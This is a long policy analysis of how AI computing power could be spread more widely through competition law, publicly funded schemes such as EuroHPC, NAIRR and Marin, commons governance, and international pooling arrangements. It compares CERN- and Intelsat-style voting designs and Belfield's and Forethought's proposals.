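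Competition law is also limited by how long cases take. The US government sued Google over internet search in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025, when he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would increase about a hundredfold during a case of that length. The EU sets rules in advance, which is faster, but compute would still grow more than fourfold between the opening of the cloud investigations and the compliance deadline in June 2027. The UK inquiry took almost 22 months to reach a recommendation, and an opinion article in Computer Weekly, *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, asks the CMA for enforceable commitments quickly.

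Fast growth in the supply of chips also makes a late rule more useful. An equal-access duty that covered only new chips would apply to most of the market within a year, as would a registry that starts with new chips. The delay does more lasting harm if a developer fails for lack of compute or signs a ten-year contract before the duty takes effect.

People who worry mainly about safety object instead that more competition could push developers to release models sooner, and that competition law could get in the way if they tried to slow down together. A court might see an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models as much like an agreement between two manufacturers to limit production. Lawmakers could exempt safety agreements that a regulator had approved and published. Without such an exemption, a rule meant to stop companies from gaining too much power could discourage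 the restraint that more than 1,300 of their employees asked for in July 2026.

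## What does publicly funded and shared compute achieve?

Governments can also spread compute by owning, funding or buying it for researchers, small firms or public bodies. This public compute has given thousands of researchers time on chips they could not have afforded, and some teams have used it to train large models that anyone can download. But the chips in the main European, British and Indian schemes add up to less than 5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

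### Four ways to turn money into access

A government can buy machines, buy time on a company's machines, or pay part of the bills of the company's users. Research projects can also run on donated chips. Each of these arrangements gives control over the computing power to a different party.

| Route | Who owns the chips | Who chooses the users | What can end the access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
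| Buying a machine | A public body | A public committee | Budget cuts, or chips that are too old | JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany |
| Buying time | A company | The government, for the hours it has bought | The end of the contract | The EU's planned "gigafactories" |
| Subsidising users | Companies | The government decides who qualifies | The end of the subsidy | India's national scheme |
| Donation | The donor or a cloud company | The donor picks a project, which decides what to run | The donor's next decision | Marin, an open American research project |

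Only the first route makes the public an owner, with the power to refuse a job or keep one running. Renting is quicker and leaves the provider with the ageing chips, but the public has no hardware left when the contract ends.

Access to donated chips can be the least secure. The Marin project began at Stanford University in 2024 with chips from Google. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes training one of its early models on spare chips that Google could take back at any time. The project had one full-time worker at the time, who could not keep the run going on such an unstable supply, and the team eventually moved to a steadier set of chips to finish it.

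### Dividing the hours

Most research schemes use peer review, in which experts score proposals and the best ones get computing time. This rewards good ideas, but it takes months and favours people who already know how to write a winning proposal. It can also be very selective. An earlier European contest for AI start-ups drew 94 proposals and had four winners, who shared 8 million GPU-hours, according to the operators of LUMI, one of the two supercomputers that supplied the time. An even split would have let each winner train a model with roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.

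A lottery would take less work to run and give newcomers a better chance, but it wouldn't select for quality. Reviewers could reject the weak proposals first and then draw lots among the rest. Quotas reserve a share of computing time for each region or type of user. This spreads access more evenly, but good projects in a region with many applicants may get no time.

A subsidised price makes public money go further. If the government pays a fraction s of a price p, a budget B supports

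hours = B / (s × p)

At $2.50 an hour, $1 million covers 400,000 hours that are free to users. If the government pays only 40% of the price, the same $1 million supports 1 million hours. But users must then pay the other $1.50 an hour, so a start-up with investors benefits more than a university group with none.

However a scheme allocates compute, its managers have to choose between supporting many small projects and a few large ones. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. If 500 projects shared it equally for a year, each could do about 4 × 10²³ FLOP at the speed one European team has reached on the machine. A single project with the whole machine could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about six months, but the other 499 would get no compute during that time.

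### What the main schemes provide

The table compares each scheme with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The conversions use 16-bit speed and are rough, especially for India, whose scheme mixes many kinds of chip.

| Scheme | Hardware | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC's four largest machines | JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 | 38,000 | 2.2% |
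| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI and Dawn | 6,000 | 0.3% |
| India's subsidised chips | About 38,000 chips owned by private companies | 30,000 | 1.7% |
| Marin | 768 donated Nvidia GB200 chips | 1,900 | 0.1% |
| EU gigafactories, first phase | Planned minimum | 220,000 | 13% |
| EU gigafactories, full size | Planned minimum | 600,000 | 34% |

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is missing from the table because it has no fleet of its own. It shares machines and cloud credits that government agencies and companies contribute. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, with over 25 companies and non-profits as partners. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits at the start, enough to rent about 900 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour each.

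On 1 September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the project, announced a permanent operations centre. Supercomputing centres in San Diego and Austin will run it. They will manage the contributors, operate a single national portal for researchers, and move the useful parts of the pilot into permanent infrastructure. The centre should make access less dependent on a temporary programme, although the companies can still decide how much to contribute.

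A month earlier, NSF had announced a $100 million programme to fund up to ten regional AI hubs, with no more than one per state or region. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, explains that the money is mainly for coordination, training and teaching, while universities, local governments, charities and companies pool their own computing resources. If NSF instead spent the full $100 million on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it would get about 7,000 H100-equivalents, without the buildings or power to run them. The programme will therefore help most in regions whose universities and companies already have computing resources to pool.

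California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. The state's SB 53 calls for a group of experts to design a public cloud cluster and report by 1 January 2027. But the law doesn't specify how many chips the cluster should have, and even the planning depends on funding from the legislature.

The UK has built more. Isambard-AI in Bristol cost about £225 million and has 5,448 GH200 chips, and the smaller Dawn machine in Cambridge uses Intel chips. Approved researchers and small companies can use both for free. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the country's public AI compute twentyfold by 2030. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world's AI compute would grow by the same factor in just over three years.

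India chose to subsidize rentals rather than build public machines. The government pays up to 40% of the cost when approved users rent chips from a list of private companies, and users have paid an average of about ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. This got India many more chips than Britain without waiting for a new building. But the companies still own the chips and could rent them to other customers if the subsidy ended.

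### Europe's factories and gigafactories

The EU's supercomputing body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, pools money from the EU and participating countries. It runs 19 "AI Factories" in 16 countries. These combine supercomputers with staff who help companies and researchers use them. Its *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the investment at €2.6 billion. Start-ups and small firms get free support.

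The newest of the machines is LUMI-AI in Finland, which will cost €388 million. EuroHPC and six countries are paying for it, and Bull, which the French state owns, will build it with chips from the American firm AMD (Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*).

The gigafactories would be much larger and mostly private. EuroHPC wants four medium-sized ones and three large ones. The medium-sized ones would start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents each and grow to 75,000, and the large ones would start with 40,000 each and grow to 100,000. Companies would build and run them. Governments would be early customers, buying computer time they could pass on to researchers, public bodies and small firms.

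The planned budget is €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors (DW, 2026). Only about €1 billion is committed so far (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). According to EuroHPC's preliminary figures, this comes from the EU, which has secured €100 million for each medium site and €200 million for each large one. Member states are supposed to match it. Another €4 billion from the EU, also to be matched, depends on its 2028–2035 budget.

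The public would control only a small part of the chips. At €2.20 per H100-hour (roughly the $2.50 assumed above), the first €2 billion would buy about 900 million hours, enough to run 21,000 chips non-stop for five years. That is just under a tenth of the chips in the first phase. The full €10 billion would buy about a sixth of the 600,000 chips. These shares will be larger if prices fall, and EuroHPC will favour bidders that offer public users a low price.

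Private customers would use the rest, and some of them could be the companies Europe wants to depend on less. EuroHPC's June plans allowed "international hyperscalers" to sign up as major customers and keep control of the capacity they rent. As safeguards, the lead company must be EU-owned, and a public body with members from the Commission and the funding countries must approve changes of control and sensitive foreign customers. The operators must also keep the sites "immune from extraterritorial interferences", but they can't fully do this because they must obey any American restrictions on the American chips they buy.

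Europe's AI gigafactory plan has attracted interest more easily than formal bids. An early call drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. The formal call opened on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. EuroHPC had received no bids by October, when it extended the deadline to 3 December (Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026)). The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline proves little, since companies usually submit large bids at the last moment.

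EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) then moved the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to approve their share of the money, but kept the December date for the large sites. Winners are supposed to start operating within 18 months of selection, so the first sites might open in the second half of 2028. The first-phase minimum of 220,000 H100-equivalents was equal to just over 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, that minimum will be about 0.06% of it by the end of 2028.

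### Marin's model on donated chips

In August 2026 Marin began training a model that has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori donated the chips, which stood in CoreWeave's data centres. Marin publishes its code, data recipe and experiments as it goes. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena, the non-profit organisation that employs Marin's engineers, published a forecast of the model's performance and a planned finish date of 1 December.

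The first and longest stage of training ended almost four weeks early, on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 6 × 2.3 × 10¹⁰ × 1.8 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) gives a planned total of 2.7 × 10²⁴ for slightly more tokens. The planned total is about a quarter of the EU's threshold for "systemic risk" and one thirty-seventh of the 10²⁶ operations in the American rules. At $2.50 per H100-hour, about 80 days on these chips would cost $9 million. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done the same work in about two hours at the same efficiency.

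The limited gift affected the design. Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team had until December to produce the best model it could, and allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. The team chose parts mainly by how fast they would run in practice on the chips, and kept close to designs that had already worked in two smaller runs. Marin had only one attempt, whereas a developer with a hundred times as many chips could try an unusual design and start again if it failed.

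Marin lacked good training data as well as compute. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) estimates that Snowball, a smaller Marin model, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. He notes that very little good public data exists for the later stages of training, in which a model learns from practice answers. Other young companies buy such data privately or hire large teams to make up for the shortage. Free chips do not solve this problem, although Marin's published data and code reduce it for the next team.

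### Domyn's model on a public supercomputer

The Italian company Domyn is attempting a larger project on existing, publicly owned computers in Europe. In June 2026 its EUROPA consortium, which includes two German Fraunhofer research institutes, won a Commission contest to build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)). The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing resources for a year. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, entrants needed a private company in the lead and experience with models of over 100 billion parameters. These requirements kept out most universities and start-ups.

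The consortium's test model has 952 billion parameters and uses about 33 billion of them for each token. At first, each chip on JUPITER processed only 90 tokens a second. JUPITER's designers built it for many kinds of science, and its network between servers is slow. A GPU can exchange data with its own server's processor 36 times faster than with a GPU in another server. The team raised the speed to about 1,300 tokens a second by changing the software to send less data over the network and keep computing while data is in transit (Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*).

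This result comes from a speed test on groups of 384 chips and not yet from a finished model, but it makes a very large run plausible. If the prize were worth 2.5% of JUPITER alone, the consortium would have 600 chips for a year. At 1,300 tokens a second each, they could process about 25 trillion tokens and do 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice Marin's total. At the original speed, they would have processed less than 2 trillion tokens. The software work therefore had the same effect as using fourteen times as many chips, and some of it is now in free tools that other users of public machines can adopt.

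Swiss public institutions used the Alps supercomputer to train Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shared public machines can therefore produce large models, but they produce few, and each one needs special treatment on a machine that hundreds of other projects want to use.

Domyn has raised over $1 billion, mostly in debt, and will own its next supercomputer, The Next Web's *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* reports, so it does not plan to rely on public machines forever. A company like this can use public compute to prove itself before investors pay for something bigger.

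### Could users govern compute as a commons?

In all these schemes, officials or donors decide who gets chips, but supporters of a "compute commons" want the users to decide together. They draw on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations without private owners or government control. The communities that lasted tended to follow eight principles, such as being clear about who belonged, letting the users change the rules, and punishing small offences lightly and repeated ones more heavily.

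*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the eight principles to five resources: data, compute, models, knowledge and energy. It calls NAIRR a "state-anchored quasi-commons". NAIRR monitors use and has an advisory structure, but administrators set the rules on who qualifies and how much each user gets. EuroHPC does best on the principle of nested levels, since national centres work within a European body, but its users don't govern it either.

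Compute is an awkward fit for Ostrom's theory because she studied resources that were hard to fence off, so people had to cooperate, whereas a data-centre owner can lock anyone out in seconds. Users can govern a cluster only if its owner gives them that right, and the owner can take it back unless a contract or law prevents this. Garrido-Merchán accepts much of this, and writes that a commons is both necessary and difficult because it is easy to deny people compute.

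A modest version would be easy to try, with JUPITER's users electing half of the committee that allocates its time. Users would know better than officials which projects waste computing time, and a government could not quietly cut off an unpopular research group. But current users might vote to keep the time for themselves, so the committee would need members who represent people still waiting for access.

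Sharing compute does not help much if the results stay private. In Garrido-Merchán's words, pooled compute that trains a closed model "has redistributed effort without redistributing power". Marin's donated chips are under private control, but nearly everything it makes with them is openly available. Domyn's contest required an open model, which seems a sensible condition for any large grant of public compute.

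### A share for every citizen

Some people want to go further and give compute to everyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that "universal basic compute" might replace the idea of universal basic income. Each person would get a share of the compute behind a powerful model, and could use it, sell it or donate it.

Each person's slice would be small. Dividing the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 among 8.2 billion people gives each person about three and a half minutes of an H100 a day, or 21 hours a year, worth about $50 at $2.50 an hour. It would still be useful for running a model, since it comes to about 100,000 tokens a day with the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, more than most people could read.

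People would have to pool their shares to train a model. A run the size of Marin's would need a year's compute from about 170,000 people, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need the same from more than 3 million. In principle this could give the public power over AI development, because a developer would have to persuade millions of people to contribute their shares before it could train a frontier model.

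Whether it did so would depend on the rules for selling shares. If people could sell theirs, most would probably take the $50, and the same few developers would end up with the compute. Citizens would have a small income but no more say than before. If people couldn't sell, many shares would go unused while researchers waited for chips. A compromise would let people lend their share to one named project at a time and refuse the next if they wished.

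Either way, a share is a right to use computers that someone else owns. Governments would first have to buy the chips or force their owners to give up some computing time, and no government has proposed doing this for the world's compute. A country could start by sharing its own compute. If everyone in Britain had an equal share of the UK's 6,000 public H100-equivalents, each person would get about eight seconds a day on one H100-equivalent.

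### The case against public compute, and the replies

Critics complain that public money ends up with the companies whose power it is meant to reduce. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure the gigafactories can get American hardware. Open Future, a European think tank, objects in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that public money will guarantee demand for sites run on a "market-driven model". The Commission expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion. The €200 million of public money planned for a medium site's first phase is about 5% of that, which gives the public, as a customer, limited influence over the site's owner.

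This is a good argument against buying time in someone else's data centre, but a weaker one against buying machines. A supplier that has already delivered its chips can't easily take them back, and a public owner can choose different suppliers over time. LUMI-AI will use European networking and cooling as well as AMD chips, which at least reduces dependence on Nvidia. But Europe still has no alternative of its own to the most advanced American AI chips, and EuroHPC only encourages gigafactories to consider European hardware in their second phase.

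Public machines also become outdated quickly. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) lists JUPITER among the world's ten most powerful systems in November, but that ranking leaves out most companies' AI clusters. If the world's compute keeps growing at its recent rate, a machine bought today will have less than a hundredth of its present share after five years. Governments make this worse by buying rarely and in large amounts. Chips become more cost-effective each year, so a government that spread its budget over five yearly purchases would get more compute in total, though it would start with less.

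Older chips are still useful for research. Most researchers don't need this year's fastest chips to study climate models, test a small language model or look for flaws in someone else's model. A university that can't get 2026 chips can still benefit from access to 2023 ones.

The most serious criticism of public compute is that it helps science without changing who controls frontier AI. Judged by scale, this is correct, because the schemes described here are too small to produce a rival to OpenAI. Their largest finished run, Apertus, used about a sixteenth of 10²⁶ FLOP, and NSF's entire hub budget would not cover one run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the earlier estimate of $170 million.

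Public compute can be valuable without producing a rival to OpenAI. Governments and courts need experts who can check an AI company's claims without working for it, and those experts need chips to learn on. Models like Apertus also serve languages that a commercial developer might neglect. NSF's $100 million would rent enough compute for about ten runs of Marin's size, which could support a good deal of independent research.

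Public compute also avoids the danger of scattered chips, because it gives more people access while keeping the chips in a few known buildings. Operators still have to check large jobs carefully, since someone could use a public cluster to train a harmful model.

To advance frontier AI, a government would have to give one project most of a very large machine for months and turn away nearly everyone else. Few countries could pay for such a machine alone, and Europe's delays show that even wealthy countries can struggle to agree on who pays.

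## Could countries own compute jointly or share decisions about it?

Frontier compute costs more than most countries can spend alone, so some governments want to buy it together, and others want common rules for whoever owns it. Canada is joining the EU's supercomputer network, and a group of European countries has agreed to set up a joint frontier laboratory. Both are small compared with the largest American developers. The most ambitious plans include the United States and usually give it the final say.

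### Three ways to pool

The usual model for a joint laboratory is CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 because none could compete alone with the United States and the Soviet Union. People use the phrase "CERN for AI" loosely. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses it for a joint effort to develop AI securely, safely and in the global interest, while others mean a European project to catch up.

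The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* sets out a detailed plan for a laboratory that the EU would found with close partners, including the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, with about €25 billion for data centres. The centre estimates that buying and connecting 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs €400 million. At that price, €25 billion would pay for the equivalent of roughly 780,000 H100s, a little under half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

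In an alliance, countries keep machines on their own territory and share the computing time. EuroHPC partly works this way. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) lists its funding as €3 billion from EU programmes, matching money from member states and €900 million from private partners. EuroHPC paid half the cost of the LUMI supercomputer in Finland and allocates half of its computing time, while the countries that paid the rest divide the other half. Non-EU countries can join, as Canada is now doing, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026).

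The third design leaves chips with their owners and creates an agency to set conditions on their use. Haydn Belfield proposes such an agency, modelled on the IAEA's nuclear inspectors, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

| | Joint laboratory | Alliance of national machines | Agency that sets conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | A small group that can share secrets | Countries with machines or money to contribute | Ideally every country with large clusters |
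| Funding | A large common budget | National spending plus some joint money | Dues for staff and inspectors |
| Votes decide | What to train and release | How to divide the shared hours | The standards, and who meets them |
| Location of the chips | One site or a few | Each member's territory | Wherever the owners keep them |
| Protection against seizure by the host | A treaty, shared keys or sites in several countries | A host can take only its own machine | There are no joint chips to seize, but members can stop selling chips to a violator |

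### What earlier projects show

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that a new international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI treaty that asked China to stop frontier training before the United States gave anything up would probably fail for the same reason.

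CERN succeeded with a less threatening technology. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens attribute its success to a binding treaty, purely public funding, a single main site, and a council with one scientific and one political delegate from each country. They object that the Commission has described its planned AI gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI" when the gigafactories have none of these features. The Centre for Future Generations' plan would not fully meet their standard either, since it accepts private money and uses several sites. It also uses an EU legal form instead of a new treaty because this is faster. EuroHPC, which has such a form, was operating ten months after it was proposed, while a treaty organisation could take years. However, a treaty would be harder for a later government to abandon.

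CERN offers little guidance on keeping secrets. Belfield points out that its research has no significant military use, whereas a frontier model might be a strategic asset that members' rivals would try to steal. Chatham House adds that CERN has focused on fundamental science rather than the technical standards an AI safety body would need.

One country can dominate an international institution that has many members. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, has many member states, and foreign scientists sit on its supervisory bodies. But *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (2026) finds that Russia dominates the institute's policies because it provides most of the money and staff, and very few foreigners hold leading posts.

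Urenco, which enriches uranium, is a closer match for AI because its product has both commercial and military uses. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop the technology together in 1970. Ownership is still divided into thirds, and German power companies hold the German share. Each country has a plant, so a government that seized the one on its territory would risk its stake in the others. The three governments must all agree on sensitive matters such as sharing the technology. But sharing weakened security. A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to make nuclear weapons.

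Even a host country with strong courts may intervene in a foreign-owned business. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's operations in China, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. China achieved more by withholding parts that the Netherlands and its neighbours needed than it could have expected to achieve through a lawsuit.

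### Votes that follow the money

Countries that pay most of the cost will usually want most of the votes. In a hypothetical example, five countries pay €30 billion for a joint laboratory and vote in proportion to their payments.

| Member | Payment | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €12 billion | 40% |
| France | €7.5 billion | 25% |
| UK | €4.5 billion | 15% |
| Canada | €3 billion | 10% |
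| Netherlands | €3 billion | 10% |

If a decision needs at least a fraction T of the votes, a member with a share s can block it alone when

s > 1 − T

Suppose releasing a model needs two-thirds of the votes. Any member with more than a third can then block a release alone, as Germany could. France couldn't, but it could gain a veto by paying just over €3.75 billion more, which would raise its share above a third (€11.25 billion of €33.75 billion). Germany would still have almost 36% and keep its veto. Capping each member's votes at 30% would prevent both vetoes, but Germany might then refuse to pay so much.

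Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network, had weighted votes and a guaranteed role for smaller members. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says each country's vote was based on its use of the system, which the members first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% in 1964 and could never fall below 50.5% under the interim agreement. Important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. However, the extra requirement for decisions on budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. European countries could delay these decisions but not block them if Canada, Japan and Australia all sided with the United States.

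Forethought has since drafted a similar plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), for AI that could do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people. The project's nine founders would be the United States, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. The rest would go to later investors and to countries that agreed not to train frontier models.

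The United States could decide most questions alone. Major ones, such as a model's goals or the release of its parameters, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could block these decisions, but so could any four other founders, who might have less than 8% of the votes between them.

The treaty would have to say how to count shares owned by companies, which can invest but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% reserved for later investors and the treaty excluded those shares from the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. It would then pass the two-thirds test alone, and the count of founders would be the only check on it.

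Half the data centres would be in the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and unlocking the model's encrypted parameters would require six founders. These measures are meant to deter the United States from seizing the data centres on its soil once the project succeeded. The shared keys would protect a stored model better than a running one, because the chips have to decrypt the parameters to use them, and a host that broke the hardware's protection could copy them.

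### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield combines an agency and a joint project in one package:

1. National regulators would require developers to report frontier training runs in advance and, later, to get approval. A developer that refused could lose the right to build up a large stock of chips.
2. An International AI Agency would agree common standards, check that countries followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI.
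3. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop members from selling large quantities of leading chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant.
4. The United States, allied governments and leading companies would build clusters and train frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

Access to chips gives countries a reason to keep to the package, because those that want to stay at the frontier have to keep buying new generations. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea host the main suppliers, so a few governments could enforce a refusal to sell. But the United States would have to use chip sales consistently as a reward for following safety rules, and its deal over Nvidia's H200 sales to China suggests that it might sometimes put revenue first.

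The regulators and the agency would spread some decision rights, since a company could no longer decide alone to start a dangerous run. The partnership would concentrate them. Belfield compares it to the American-led F-35 fighter jet programme, in which allies share the cost and get different levels of access. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by US security agencies, and the US government would probably make the final decisions. Allies could object or leave. If the pilot went well, manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Belfield accepts that this would reduce the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

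He argues that rising costs will leave only a few projects anyway, and that a project run by several democratic governments would be harder to misuse than one run by a company or a single state. He ranks the allied project above both for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but second to a national project for security and last for feasibility. The comparison depends on allies having real influence. If the UK left, the partnership would lose money and researchers but keep all its clusters. The damage would be much greater, though it would take years to appear, if the Netherlands left and stopped ASML from supplying the partnership's chip factories.

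Together, the four institutions would concentrate control in one bloc centred on the United States. They would spread costs and access to finished models more than ownership or decision-making. Countries could adopt the first three without the partnership. That would leave several competing developers under common rules, but the chip-selling countries would still decide who could enter the market. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call this an unfair division between countries, as they do with the nuclear treaty.

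### What governments want

The United States has little interest in an agency with power over American chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Scher and Thiergart note that the country may not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security preserve its lead. It would more readily accept a club in which it had a veto than such an agency.

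In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a wider forum, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China would gain most from a body in which the United States had no special vote. Belfield expects security fears to keep China out of his agency and partnership. Forethought would encourage China to join as an ordinary member, and leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make that more likely. China would still have to accept an American majority on most questions and stop its own frontier training. It has little reason to do so when its best open-weight models are close behind the best public American ones.

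Chip-making countries want to keep the factories and machines that give them influence. In October 2025 Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that Taiwan would not agree to an American idea of splitting chip production equally between the two countries. The Dutch government has argued for oversight of AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission want mandatory testing of frontier AI and perhaps an international body to oversee it. The Netherlands could put pressure on the United States through ASML, a Dutch company, but doing so would reduce ASML's sales and might provoke retaliation.

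Canada has become the most active of the middle powers, countries that have some influence but cannot match the two leaders alone. At Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that middle powers had to act together because those not at the table were on the menu. Canada is spending billions on domestic public supercomputers and commercial data centres, according to *Canada cannot rent its AI future forever* (Sandle, 2026). It has also formed an AI alliance with Germany, described in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), Canada's UN ambassador, David Lametti, explains a policy of building national capacity and joining a different coalition for each issue. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) supports a proposal for a formal charter between Canada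 and the EU.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can keep a meaningful choice between the United States and China if they act collectively. Their combined compute is modest. By Epoch AI's figures, about 18% of the compute sold since 2022, or about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, is outside those two countries. American companies operate 48% of foreign data-centre projects, measured by investment. If they operate the same share of this compute, that leaves about 1.9 million H100-equivalents for everyone else, barely more than OpenAI alone was using.

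European countries are starting a joint lab with about a thirtieth of the money that the Centre for Future Generations thinks a competitive one needs. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the European Future AI Lab will start with over €1 billion and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027. If the lab spent €1 billion only on renting chips at €2.20 an hour each, it could pay for about six training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, with nothing left for staff or failed experiments.

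Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, objects that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. This is a serious problem for any plan to pool compute because the American government would be promising access to chips that it mostly doesn't own. Belfield proposes bringing the companies in as partners who can profit, since buying them out would cost trillions of dollars. That would give the companies a strong position in negotiating who may use the results.

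### Countries with little compute

Poorer countries have no chips to pool and little money to buy a vote. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. The whole sum would rent about 137,000 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour each, but the fund would also have to pay for skills training and data. Contributions would be voluntary. African governments had proposed a $60 billion African AI fund at a summit in Kigali in April 2025.

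The UN General Assembly also created a scientific panel on AI and an annual governance dialogue in August 2025. These let countries without chips take part in discussions but don't provide them with compute. Belfield notes that a French government commission had earlier proposed a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing in developing countries. Contributions of computer time might work better than money because they would grow with the industry.

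Forethought's project would reserve 10% of its shares for countries that agree not to train frontier models. Half of those shares would be divided equally among the countries and half by population. Nigeria, with nearly 3% of the world's people, would get about 0.17% of the project, a stake worth $1.7 billion if the project became worth $1 trillion. But only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board, so Nigeria would share in the profits without being represented on the board.

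Such countries still have bargaining power, because a data centre in a country with no safety rules could train a model that harms everyone. Richer countries therefore have reason to pay for their cooperation. Belfield compares this with environmental treaties that combine safety rules with a share of the benefits.

### Why a leader might agree

| Party | What it would have to give up | What it could gain |
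|---|---|---|
| United States | The freedom to train or release the strongest models alone | Money, researchers and a secure supply of chips |
| China | Independent frontier training, or secrecy about its clusters | Legal access to leading chips and a view of American projects |
| Chip-making countries | The freedom to sell to outsiders | Votes and guaranteed orders |
| Other middle powers | Money and perhaps their own frontier models | Access to the best models and some influence over them |
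| Countries with little compute | The option of hosting unregulated data centres | Cheap access and a share of the profits |

The American concession is the hardest to obtain, but Intelsat shows that it is possible. The United States could have built a satellite network alone but chose to share one, because it wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. In return for control of the early decisions, it promised to renegotiate later. From 1973 the new agreement capped the American share of votes at 40%, and the American company that managed the system began to hand over management.

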